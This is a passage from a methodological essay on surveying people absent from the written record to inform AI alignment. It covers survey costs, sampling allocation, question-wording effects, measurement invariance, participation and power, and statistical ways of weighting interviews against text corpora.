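| Value surveys behind PLURAL | 156,658 | 92 | Those spoken by at least 15% of a country | Probability | None in most countries |
| Deliberative Polls in Uganda, Ghana and Tanzania | 996 | 3 | Local languages | Probability | None |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | 1,103 | 69 | 7 | Opt-in panel | Reading, internet |
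| Anthropic's public constitution | 1,002 | 1 | English | Opt-in, with quotas | Reading, English, internet, AI |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | About 1,000 | 19 | English, but any language for explanations | Opt-in | Reading, English, internet |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | 5 | Hired annotators | Reading, some English, internet |
| Project Vaani | 158,441 | 1 | 105 | Local recruitment in each district | None |

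The value surveys, the African polls and Vaani all accepted people who can't read, but they have other gaps. The value surveys often miss people who speak only a minority language. Men outnumbered women in the Ugandan polls, which covered just two districts. Vaani's speakers only described pictures, so they revealed little about their values.

The four online projects mostly repeat the written record's bias towards people who read and have a good internet connection. However, Global Dialogues collects opinions from countries whose people publish little in English, and Community Alignment records choices made in Hindi, which is rare in chatbot data. Anthropic's experiment repeats the bias most closely, because its participants were Americans who had recently read and talked about AI.

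### Countries listed and people within reach

A long list of countries can make coverage look broader than it is. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but they count countries by where participants were born. The researchers recruited English speakers through Prolific. Outside Britain and the United States, they set up a separate study for each of 33 countries where Prolific had more than one eligible member, so a country could qualify with only two. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Britain and the United States still supplied over 40% of the participants.

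Suppose a country has 15 million adults, 30 of whom are eligible panel members, and researchers recruit ten of them for a study. The researchers can list the country among those studied, although the 14,999,970 adults who were not eligible had no chance of taking part.

PLURAL had survey answers from Malaysia and Zimbabwe but couldn't find enough evaluators in either country on Prolific. Most Malaysians are online, so the shortage in Malaysia probably has more to do with where Prolific recruits than with internet access.

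Zimbabweans are not especially hard to reach by other means. Afrobarometer's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) describes a telephone survey there that used random dialling, had a target of 1,200 people and took 12 days.

Even Afrobarometer's coverage has large gaps, because the 40 countries it hopes to survey by the end of 2027 have almost 80% of Africa's population, not all of it. Money is only part of the reason. Niger's military government refused permission for the last round, and conflict or unrest prevented surveys in Ethiopia and Sudan. In Burkina Faso, so many people had fled their homes that Afrobarometer could not combine its sample with those from other countries.

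### What an interview costs

Before an interview, researchers have to pay to find participants, translate the questions and train interviewers who speak the language. They then pay for the interviewers' time and travel, the participants' time, and the transcription, coding and analysis of the answers. Group discussions also need moderators. In Tamale, 208 people met in 15 groups for two days each, which took 30 days of moderators' work.

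For fieldwork, the UN Statistics Division's *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* uses a simple model that separates the cost of adding a place from the cost of adding a household:

Cost = (places × cost per place) + (households × cost per household)

The cost per place covers maps, permission from local officials and a list of the homes there. The cost per household covers finding and interviewing the people in it.

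Suppose each place adds $200 to a survey's cost and each interview adds $20. Afrobarometer's usual 1,200 interviews in 150 places would then cost $54,000. Halving the interviews in each place, from eight to four, would require 300 places and raise the total to $84,000. If neighbours' answers have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 interviews would provide as much information as 923 independent ones, up from 706. The team would pay 56% more for 31% more information, which helps explain why survey organisations accept clustered samples.

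Online panels avoid most of these costs. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to £10.50 per person, or £15,750 for 1,500 people. At the same rate, 1,000 speakers of each of 100 languages would receive £1.05 million, or about $1.3 million at the exchange rate of the time. This total excludes the panel's fee, translation and analysis. The estimate also assumes that a panel has 1,000 speakers of each language, which is true of very few languages.

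Afrobarometer's accounts give a better idea of what it costs to reach people who aren't on a panel. It spent $3.94 million on data collection at its standard sample sizes in 2024 and 2025. The Guardian Nigeria's *Economic hardship persists across Africa despite signs of recovery* reports 50,961 interviews in those years, so each cost about $77. Staff, training, travel and other survey expenses bring the total to $10.34 million, or $203 per interview. Staff pay came to $4.8 million, more than the fieldwork. Both per-interview figures are approximate because the accounts include some surveys outside the main round.

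Surveys of living standards are much more expensive. Espey (2018), in *Household surveys shape policy investment*, puts the cost of a World Bank-supported survey at about $1.7 million per country, compared with roughly $272,000 for Afrobarometer. Kilic, Serajuddin and colleagues (2017), in *Costing Household Surveys for Monitoring Progress Toward Ending Extreme Poverty*, budgeted $692 million for 390 such surveys in the 78 poorest countries, plus $253 million for technical assistance. These surveys record what households earn, own and eat in far more detail than a study of values needs. But adding ten questions about values to one of them could cost little, because interviewers are already visiting the households.

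Phone interviews are cheaper than face-to-face ones, but estimates of the saving vary a lot. Collins, Glazerman and Wuyts (2025), in *Survey Mode Effects on Financial and Livelihood Outcomes*, say a completed interview costs about three times as much in person as by phone. Innovations for Poverty Action's *What Do We Really Know about Phone Surveying* cites one study that put the ratio at only 1.61, after adjusting for the number of questions, and other estimates that put it above ten. At these ratios, a phone version of Afrobarometer's $77 face-to-face interview would cost from under $8 to $48.

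Automated calls save on interviewers but still cost money. *A cost study for mobile phone health surveys using interactive voice response* reports total costs of $86,049 in Uganda and $203,122 in Bangladesh, in 2017 dollars.

Deliberative events cost far more per person. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* puts in-person Deliberative Polls at $1 million to $2 million and global assemblies at over $10 million, and says Global Dialogues was meant to avoid such costs. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, a national American poll in 1996 cost $4 million for almost 500 people, or more than $8,000 each.

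Published budgets can also omit some costs. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for a citizens' assembly that was worth close to $500,000 including private support and volunteered staff time. Costs in Uganda were probably much lower than in the United States. The 418 participants in the two Ugandan polls each received about seven dollars a day, for a total of less than $6,000.

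The next table applies these prices to the imaginary project with 100 languages. The phone estimate takes a third of Afrobarometer's fieldwork cost.

| Method | Unit cost | Cost for 100 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay alone, at PRISM's rate | £10.50 per person | About $1.3 million |
| Phone interviews | About $26 per person | $2.6 million |
| Face-to-face interviews, fieldwork only | $77 per person | $7.7 million |
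| Face-to-face interviews, all survey expenses | $203 per person | $20.3 million |
| In-person Deliberative Polls | $1–2 million per event | $100–200 million |

The first four rows assume 1,000 people per language. The last assumes one event per language, probably with a few hundred people at each.

The cost per interview would probably be higher for small languages, because each language needs its own translation and trained interviewers however few people take part. If this preparation costs $20,000 per language, it adds $20 per interview when 1,000 people take part and $200 when 100 do. A team that adds languages therefore can't keep its costs constant by interviewing fewer people in each.

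### More people or harder-to-reach people

The cheapest survey methods tend to have the same requirements, such as literacy, that keep people out of the written record. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Phone Surveys* notes that literacy limits surveys by text message and that web surveys are less common in low-income countries. People who can't read can still answer questions in a phone call, but they need a phone and a signal.

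Suppose 80% of a country's adults live in towns and have phones, while 20% live in villages without them. A phone interview costs $20 and a village visit $80. With $60,000, researchers could phone 3,000 townspeople and get a margin of error of 1.6 points. If 30% of townspeople and 70% of villagers agree with a statement, the researchers would estimate 30% agreement when the true figure is 38%.

For the same money, the researchers could phone 2,000 townspeople and visit 250 villagers. They would do a quarter fewer interviews but would include villagers, who make up a fifth of the country. After weighting, the margin of error would grow to only 2.0 points, and the estimate would no longer be eight points too low.

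Large survey programmes already combine methods in this way. Since 2020, the World Bank has supported more than 200,000 phone interviews in six African countries alongside its in-person surveys. Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues (2026), in *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys*, report that the two together can provide frequent data at a much lower unit cost than in-person surveys alone, though researchers still have to correct for people without phones.

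Collins and colleagues recommend starting with phone interviews, following up in person, and keeping a random group of in-person interviews as a check. Their experiment involved 1,333 members of village savings groups in Uganda. The response rate was ten points higher in person than by phone, and people interviewed in person reported more saving and less hunger, possibly to make a good impression. The differences appeared in questions about behaviour, not attitudes, which is encouraging for studies of values. However, the results are preliminary and come only from savings group members.

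Researchers must also decide how to divide interviews among groups of different sizes. Imagine a population in which one language group makes up 90% and ten others make up 1% each. A team can afford 11,000 interviews. The margin of error for the whole population is approximately:

Margin = 1.96 × √(Σ Wᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is a group's share of the population, pᵢ is the share of the group that agrees with a statement, and nᵢ is the number of people interviewed in it. If every group is evenly divided, three ways of allocating the interviews give these margins:

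| Allocation | Interviews in the large group | Interviews in each small group | Margin for the whole population | Margin for a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 9,900 | 110 | 0.9 points | 9.3 points |
| In proportion to the square root of population | 5,350 | 565 | 1.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.8 points | 3.1 points |

Equal samples make the small groups' results three times as precise and the overall result a third as precise. The small groups supply 10,000 of the 11,000 interviews but only 10% of the weighted answer. The other 90% comes from the remaining 1,000 interviews, so the survey estimates the overall average only about as precisely as a simple random sample of 1,230 people would.

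A team that mainly wants to know about groups missing from the written record should usually accept that loss, because a global average gives almost no information about a group that makes up 1% of the population. The square-root rule is a good compromise because it adds 0.3 points to the overall margin of error and more than halves the margin for each small group.

The choice is harder when interviews cost more in some groups than in others. If an interview costs $80 in the large group and $200 in the small ones, the proportional design costs about $1 million and the equal one about $2.1 million.

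### Fair pay and who funds the work

PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour, wherever they lived. That was below the British minimum wage for most adult employees, then £10.42, yet £10.50 for 70 minutes was worth nearly as much as Ugandan participants received for two full days. Paying everyone equally treats their time as equally valuable, but in a poor village a large payment may make it hard to refuse an intrusive interview. A very small payment excludes people who can't afford to miss a day's work.

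Community Alignment based participants' pay on education as well as country. A graduate's choice is no better evidence of her values than a farmer's is of his, though employers often pay graduates more. The Kenyan speech project paid for each hour of recordings that passed its checks, so someone whose slow speech led to rejections would have earned less for the same effort.

Afrobarometer's accounts have no separate line for payments to respondents. Paying all 50,961 respondents what PRISM's participants received would have cost about $680,000, less than 7% of Afrobarometer's survey expenses. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason not to pay, though payments could change who agrees to talk and lead people to expect money from the next survey.

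Most of Afrobarometer's money comes from foreign governments and foundations. Sweden's aid agency provided $2.5 million of the $7.4 million in grants Afrobarometer received in 2025, and no African government appears by name among the donors. Funding from the United States Institute of Peace fell from $1.76 million in 2024 to $81,000 in 2025. Afrobarometer says the end of the US aid agency USAID also hurt its work and derailed some of its national partners. USAID also helped pay for the World Bank's phone surveys, according to the Bank's *Living Standards Measurement Study High-Frequency Phone Surveys*. A budget decision by one government can therefore weaken several sources of evidence about the same people.

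Technology companies have paid for much of the work on AI, and they have a commercial reason to study their users. Meta designed Community Alignment to match people who already use generative AI. A farmer without a smartphone isn't a likely customer, so a donor or a government will probably have to pay to interview her.

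## Who sets the questions

Whoever pays for an interview can usually decide what it is about. Organisers then make other choices that participants seldom see, and each choice can change the result.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic | In Uganda, an advisory group settled on resettlement, land and population growth |
| Wording | The question about irrigation in Tamale described the waste water as coming from toilets |
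| Answer options | OpenAI picked the four responses that participants ranked |
| Moderation | The Collective Intelligence Project removed about three-quarters of the statements in the American vote |
| Aggregation | Anthropic stopped at 95 ideas because its own constitution had 95 |
| Action | OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt |

The early choices limit the later ones, because careful counting can't reveal people's views on a topic the questionnaire didn't cover. The focus groups in the two Ugandan districts at least gave residents some say at the first stage.

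### Keeping an issue off the agenda

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz explained why the first stage matters so much. Many of their colleagues studied power by looking at who got their way in town decisions. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues that threaten them out of public debate. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when it comes. Anyone who read the minutes would think the policy had no opponents.

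A consultation can hide opposition in the same way. A forum on how chatbots should behave starts from the assumption that companies will build them. A participant who would rather keep them out of her children's school can tell her discussion group, but unless the questionnaire includes a question about this, the results won't show how many people agree with her. The organisers may have left it out because they chose questions their sponsor could act on, without meaning to hide anything.

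Bachrach and Baratz later called these suppressed choices "nondecisions". Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the idea suggests places to look but gives researchers no usable tool. That is a fair complaint about town politics, where an issue nobody dares to raise may leave no trace. Elicitation projects can leave more evidence. Researchers can compare people's answers to an open question with the topics the organisers chose, and count the statements that moderators removed.

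### How wording and order change answers

Researchers can measure the effect of wording by giving random parts of a sample different versions of a question. Most of the classic experiments took place in the United States. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 54% of Americans thought the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75% thought it should not "allow" them. The two groups presumably felt much the same about such speeches, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

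The order of questions can matter even more. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters from abroad should be free to work in the United States. About 37% said yes when this question came first. The figure was 73% among people who had just been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, probably because refusing now looked unfair. Neither figure is wrong, because Americans distrusted communists and also believed in treating both sides alike, and the order of the questions affected which belief came to mind.

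A list of answers can also suggest a value that people would not have mentioned. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), asked Americans what is most important for children to learn to prepare for life. When the interviewer offered a list that included thinking for themselves, 62% chose it. Without a list, only 5% gave an answer of that kind.

The World Values Survey asks a very similar question. According to *Inglehart's values*, a guide to the items behind the survey's best-known indices, one index depends on whether people pick obedience and religious faith, or independence and determination, from a list of qualities that children can learn at home. The answers show how people choose among those qualities, but they are much weaker evidence that a farmer in Zimbabwe thinks about raising children in terms of independence at all.

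George Bishop and three colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of the people they asked gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. This is a reason to worry about surveys that don't offer "don't know" as an answer, especially when they ask people who have never used a computer about something as unfamiliar as AI agents.

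These effects distort measured levels of support more than measured changes in support. In a Deliberative Poll, a harsh word in a question will usually shift answers in the same direction before and after the discussions. Comparisons between countries are more vulnerable, because even a faithful translation can change what a question means.

### When one question means different things

Survey researchers say that a set of questions has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same concept in the same way in every group. They usually test for it with several questions about one concept, and assume that each answer depends on the person's real attitude:

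answer = a + b × attitude

Here b is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and a is where answers start when the attitude is zero. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes the three levels that researchers commonly test:

- *Configural* invariance means that the same questions reflect the concept in every group.
- *Metric* invariance means that b is also the same, so researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as income.
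- *Scalar* invariance means that a is the same as well, so they can compare averages.

Suppose real support for letting teenagers choose their own friends averages 6 out of 10 in one country and 5 in another. People in the first country report exactly what they think. In the second, everyone politely adds two points when a stranger reads out a statement. The recorded averages are 6 and 7, which puts the countries in the wrong order. A one-point rise in real support would still raise the recorded average by one point in both countries, so metric invariance holds, but scalar invariance fails.

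Nobody can observe real support directly, so the test checks whether the answers to any question follow a different pattern from the rest. It would detect politeness that affected the answers to only one question out of five. But if politeness added two points to all five, the test would miss it, and the second country would look more liberal.

A study in Namibia gives an example of a question that failed. Hopwood, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, analysed answers from 1,912 people to a widely used set of five statements about satisfaction with life. Among speakers of Oshiwambo, answers to "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" were almost unrelated to answers to the other four. Living one's life over is an English idiom that was difficult to translate. People took longer to answer this statement and asked the interviewers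 more questions about it.

Without that statement, the scale passed the tests for comparing averages across the three language groups, but it may still have missed what mattered most to Oshiwambo speakers. Their life satisfaction was only weakly related to income and had no clear relation to health, unlike that of the English speakers. Hopwood and colleagues suggest that relationships and duties to the community may matter more in rural villages, and recommend that future studies ask about them. Some of the difference in scores could also be due to how the questions were asked, since the English speakers filled in a paper form while the others answered an interviewer.

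Abstract political words cause similar trouble. According to *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, earlier work on the World Values Survey found that in most autocracies where democracy is popular, many people think it includes military rule or government by religious leaders. A percentage "in favour of democracy" therefore combines support for quite different forms of government.

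### The dispute over the World Values Survey's indices

Meta's researchers chose contrasting chatbot responses using Inglehart and Welzel's two value dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression. These dimensions are disputed. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that people's answers form them. Two newer indices by Welzel did somewhat better, but Alemán and Woods concluded that none of these value orientations was very comparable outside a small number of rich democracies.

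In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls that he and a colleague also had trouble when they tried to test the self-expression index earlier. The countries differed so much that their statistical models failed to produce a solution.

Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that critics were judging an index only by whether answers to its questions correlate with each other. They thought it mattered more whether the index correlates with other things that their theory says it should. For example, if countries that score high on self-expression also have more effective democracies, as the theory predicts, they would take that as evidence that the index measures something real.

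Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, added a mathematical argument. Answers on a fixed scale cannot vary much when almost everybody is at one end of it. Suppose the same 50% of people in a country approve of both divorce and abortion. The correlation between the two answers is 1. In a second country, 95% approve of divorce, including all of the 50% who approve of abortion. People there are just as consistent, but the correlation cannot exceed 0.23. The questions could therefore appear to work differently in the two countries when tested, even if everyone understood them the same way.

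Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that methods designed for such scales can deal with this. They also found the proposed alternative circular, because checking whether an index relates to democracy or wealth across countries already assumes that its scores are comparable. If people in rich countries are more eager to sound tolerant to an interviewer, a tolerance index will rise with wealth even if tolerance does not. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* (2022) makes the same point with simulations and with the survey's index of attitudes to personal choice. Welzel and two co-authors maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), arguing that the usual tests cannot distinguish a difference in meaning from a difference in averages.

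Part of the disagreement is about what an index is. Most tests treat answers to the questions as symptoms of one underlying attitude, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and his colleagues treat an index more like a total. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, where researchers can add up beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers never drink wine. This is reasonable because all three contain alcohol. With values, researchers have to decide what belongs in the same total, as they did when they put happiness and political protest in the self-expression index. People in Guatemala might group their own values quite differently.

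Bratt's results suggest that the practical damage can be small. Using 546,954 interviews from 39 countries in the European Social Survey, he found that simple national averages of trust correlated at 0.98 or higher in every round with scores adjusted for non-invariance, though the simple averages overstated the estimates' certainty. He also examined a round in which nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of being interviewed, and concluded that passing an invariance test doesn't guarantee that answers are comparable.

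These countries are mostly European and the questions were about trust, so the finding may not apply to questions about sexual morality in Nigeria and Japan. Alemán and Woods found comparisons least reliable outside rich democracies, where most of the people missing from the written record live. For those populations, reporting the answers to single questions, along with how respondents understood each question, is safer than ranking countries on an index.

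### Participation without power

Even a well-worded question may not change what the organisers do. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving citizens in city planning, described a "ladder" of eight levels of participation. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or placate the public. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and be heard but can't make anyone act. They gain real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

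*The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI initiatives, including user surveys and one-off consultations, on the middle rungs. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec belongs there because the company kept the final decision. Anthropic's 2023 experiment is harder to place because the public's votes shaped an experimental model, but Anthropic alone decided what to carry over into its products. Te Hiku Media, which controls who may use its Māori recordings, is close to the top.

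The best-known version of this criticism is *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, which warns of "participation washing". *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises this as designers benefiting at participants' expense and manufacturing consent for decisions that were not made democratically. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, distinguishes between inviting people to improve a system's performance and letting a community explore what it needs, which might not be an AI system.

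*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the same pattern holds in government, where public agencies have become very good at "documenting community input without allowing it to constrain institutional power". It quotes a public-sector director who said that sharing power "feels a little foreign". *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, notes that participation can make an existing distribution of authority look more legitimate. Meta's account of its 2025 forum gives critics some support, since it names no product that changed.

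In reply, OpenAI reasonably points to safety risks that its participants did not have to weigh. Nobody elected the thousand people who took its survey, either, and it isn't obvious that they should be able to bind the company or its other users. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for giving communities much more power, but it acknowledges that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare.

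Organisers can still commit in advance to accepting the result. In 2017 the South Korean government paused construction of two nuclear reactors and promised to respect the outcome of a public deliberation. When 59.5% of the 471 participants favoured finishing them, the government resumed construction, although the president had campaigned against the reactors.

A study can produce good evidence of people's values without giving them any power, and that may be enough for a historian or a social scientist. But participants who expect to be ignored have less reason to think carefully or return for a second round.

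### Giving participants more control

*Open questions* are the simplest remedy. They let people raise matters the organisers never considered, as parents in Bududa did when they explained why girls stayed home from distant schools. But the answers are much harder to compare. Schuman and Presser's question about children shows that researchers can't compare the share of people who volunteer an answer with the share who pick it from a list. People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. And someone has to sort the answers into categories, so the organisers' ideas can influence the results again at that stage unless people from the community help.

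*Statements contributed by participants* give the public more say over the questions, because other people can vote on them. But statements added late receive fewer votes, and a statement written in one country has no counterpart in another. Organisers can make the results somewhat more comparable by carrying the most popular or most divisive statements into the next round, or by translating them for voters elsewhere. If Kenyans voted on principles that Americans wrote, the results would show how much support those principles have in Kenya. Americans could also vote on principles that Kenyans wrote, which would show whether the Kenyans had thought of anything the Americans missed.

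*A published account of what the organisers refused* doesn't affect comparability, since it leaves the questionnaire unchanged. It would list each rejected statement or proposal, the reason, and who made the decision. Outsiders could then challenge a refusal or notice that it had gone out of date, as happened with the request that AI should report illegal activity. Organisers would have to remove details that identify people. The account would also miss objections that nobody voiced, like those of Bachrach and Baratz's silent professor.

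### Questions written by the people surveyed

Everyday Peace Indicators, a project started by Pamina Firchow and Roger Mac Ginty, let the people it surveyed write much of the questionnaire. It began in the early 2010s in communities in South Africa, South Sudan, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Firchow and Mac Ginty wanted to know what signs of peace residents themselves looked for, whereas governments and researchers often measure peace by counting battle deaths or asking experts.

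The project starts with discussion groups, often held separately for women, men and young people. Participants name the signs in daily life that they use to judge whether they are more or less at peace. Residents then meet to check the list and vote for the signs that matter most to them. Finally, interviewers turn the chosen signs into survey questions and put them to a larger group in the same community. People can do all of this aloud, so they don't need to be able to read.

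One of the best-known signs people use to judge how peaceful their area is is dogs barking at night, which can mean that strangers are about. Another is whether people feel safe walking to an outdoor toilet after dark. An outside researcher would be unlikely to think of either, and a count of battle deaths would miss both. The signs people choose are also evidence of their values, since they show what people want from peace.

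Firchow and Mac Ginty discuss the drawback in *Measuring Peace* (2017), where they compare local lists by sorting the signs of peace into broader categories. Suppose two villages each choose ten signs and have only two in common. Six of the first village's signs concern physical safety, compared with three of the second's. Researchers can conclude that safety is a larger part of the first village's idea of peace, but not that the first village is less safe. They can measure change in each village by asking the same questions again a year later.

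The researchers still have some influence under this method. They chose peace as the subject, and a community left to itself might have preferred to talk about land or debt. Some residents also have more say than others over which signs make the list. A woman who fears her husband more than strangers may not say so even in a group of women, if they are her neighbours.

A survey could combine local questions with common ones. If 20 communities each answered 30 common questions and 10 of their own, researchers could compare answers to the 30 across all the communities and would also have up to 200 questions that no outsider had written. They would have to drop 10 common questions to make room for the local ones, and they would have to pay for meetings in every community before the first interview.

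## Combining elicited answers with the written record

A team that has interviewed a few hundred people often has access to far more text on the same question, and must decide how far to trust each source when they disagree. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed that a source's size can matter little when some people are more likely than others to be included in it.

### Why 800 million writers can be worth 44 interviews

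Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers any set of data about some members of a population. The average in the data differs from the population's true average by:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- f is the share of the population that is in the data.
- σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. For a yes-or-no question it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who would say yes, so it is never more than 0.5.
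- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data (1 for people who are, 0 for people who aren't) and the answer. It is zero if the people in the data have the same average as everyone else, and positive if people who would say yes are more likely to be there.

This formula, often called Meng's identity, is exact. It holds regardless of how people came to be in the data, as long as the data record their answers correctly.

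Suppose 800 million of the world's 8 billion people have left writing that shows whether they hold a certain view. Then f is 0.1 and the middle term is √(0.9/0.1), or 3. If people are evenly divided and ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points. In this example 57.5% of writers hold the view, compared with 49.2% of everyone else, which is a fairly modest difference. But a random sample of n people typically misses by 0.5/√n, and that comes to 7.5 points when n is only 44. In general, the equivalent random sample is about:

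n_eff ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

With the same ρ, a source that covered half the world would be worth 400 interviews, and one that covered 80% would be worth 1,600. A larger source therefore helps only by covering a larger share of people, because the number of words doesn't appear in the formula.

The written record is probably worse than this example suggests, because a corpus weights people by how much they write, and some write far more than others. For unequal weights, Meng replaces (1 − f)/f with (1 − f + CV²)/f, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights among people in the data, divided by the mean weight. ρ becomes the correlation between a person's weight and their answer. If the amount people write has a CV of 3 and ρ is still 0.05, the error grows to 25 points, and data from the 800 million writers are about as informative as four interviews.

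These values of ρ are assumptions, but Meng found that much smaller ones mattered in polling for the 2016 American election. In a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. In Meng's hypothetical example, polls with the same defect that reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400. Pollsters who overlooked the defect would report a margin of error of 0.06 points when the true margin was about 5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same identity to a poll on the 2024 election.

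Researchers can't calculate ρ from the source alone, because it has no data on the people it leaves out. Pollsters can calculate it after an election by comparing their polls with the result. For values, the nearest equivalent to an election result is a good probability sample. If 60% of the 800 million writers hold a view but only 40% of a random sample do, ρ is roughly 0.20/(3 × 0.49), or 0.14.

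*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's framework leaves out every survey error except bias in who takes part. The paper responds to a study of two huge American surveys that badly overestimated how many people had been vaccinated against COVID-19. The objection matters even more for text, because readers have to infer each writer's view, and writers can be sarcastic, afraid of a censor or eager to please a patron. The paper also notes that ρ is little guide to whether a survey can track trends. If the written record overstates support for a view by 20 points in every decade, it can still show that support rose by ten points.

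### How much weight each source deserves

Suppose the text suggests that 60% of a population hold a view, while interviews with a random sample suggest 40%. A combined estimate gives the interviews a weight w and the text the rest:

estimate = w × interviews + (1 − w) × text

Call the expected squared error of the interviews v₁ and that of the text v₂. If the two errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of the combination is w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂. To find the w that makes this as small as possible, set its derivative, 2wv₁ − 2(1 − w)v₂, to zero. The result is:

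w = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

For n interviews in which 40% agree, v₁ is 40 × 60/n, or 2,400/n, in squared percentage points. The text has almost no random error because there is so much of it, but it may be biased. If the bias could go in either direction and has a standard deviation of 15 points, v₂ is 15², or 225.

With ten interviews, v₁ is 240 and w is 225/465, or 0.48, so the estimate is about 50%. With 200 interviews, v₁ is 12, w is 0.95 and the estimate is about 41%. The text has the same weight as about 11 interviews (2,400/225), however long it is. If the researchers pooled 200 interviewees with 800 million writers and counted everyone equally, the estimate would stay at 60%.

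The result depends on how biased the researchers think the text might be:

| Interviews | Bias of about 5 points | Bias of about 15 points | Bias of about 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.1% | 50.3% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 46.5% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 40.2% | 40.1% |

The amount of bias researchers assume in the written record determines the combined estimate when they have ten interviews, but hardly matters when they have a thousand. Researchers who can afford only a few interviews should therefore publish the estimate under several assumptions about the bias. They could also look for evidence of its size by comparing text with probability surveys on questions that both cover. But most of these comparisons would come from countries with plenty of text, so they would probably underestimate the bias for a community with very little.

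The calculation changes if the interviews are biased too. Suppose they come from an opt-in panel whose bias has a standard deviation of 10 points. Then v₁ is 2,400/n + 100, and the estimate moves only from 46.6% with 200 interviews to 46.2% with 10,000. Interviewing more panel members barely improves the estimate, whereas finding people outside the panel would help a lot.

A panel's bias is also likely to resemble the bias in the text, because people who join online panels are more likely than others to write. If both sources leave out the same people, they can agree closely and still be wrong. With 200 interviews, the panel alone has a typical error of 10.6 points. Adding the text reduces this to 8.6 points if the two biases are unrelated, but only to 10.2 if their correlation is 0.5.

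Published measures of precision often leave out this kind of bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual effective sample size accounts for uneven weights but not for selection bias that remains after weighting. Hadfield and Konya's estimate that a reweighted round of Global Dialogues is worth 189 random interviews has this limitation. If the remaining bias had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the round would be worth about 22 interviews on an evenly divided question.

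### Estimating opinion in small groups

The estimates so far have been for whole populations. Researchers who want estimates for a smaller group, such as elderly women in villages, may have interviewed only four of its members. *Multilevel regression with poststratification*, or MRP, is the standard method for estimating the views of such groups. Political scientists adopted it to estimate opinion in individual American states from national polls, according to *How Bayesian Analysis Cracked the Red-State, Blue-State Problem* (2014).

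Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, describes two steps. Researchers first fit a statistical model to the survey, which predicts the answer in every combination of characteristics, known as a *cell*. They then average the cells according to their size in the population, which is the poststratification step:

estimate = Σ πᶜ × yᶜ

Here πᶜ is a cell's share of the population and yᶜ is the predicted level of agreement in that cell. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020) describes a poll, taken before Belarus's 2020 presidential election, that used 700 cells combining sex, age, education, region and type of settlement.

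Few surveys have enough respondents to fill that many cells, so the model moves the result in each thin cell towards what similar cells suggest, using roughly the same weights as before. Suppose all four elderly village women in a survey agree with a statement, but the answers of other women, other elderly people and other villagers lead the model to expect 60%. If cells typically differ from the model's expectation by 10 points, the expectation has a squared error of 100, and the result from the four interviews has a squared error of 60 × 40/4, or 600. The interviews get a weight of 100/700, or about 0.14, and the estimate is about 66%. With 100 interviews in the cell, their weight would rise to 0.81.

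Researchers could use the written record in the first step by giving the model a corpus estimate for each group as one more predictor. If these estimates matched the interviews well in groups with many respondents, the model would give the estimates more weight in groups with few respondents. This is reasonable if text describes the groups with few respondents about as accurately as the others, which is doubtful for people who don't write.

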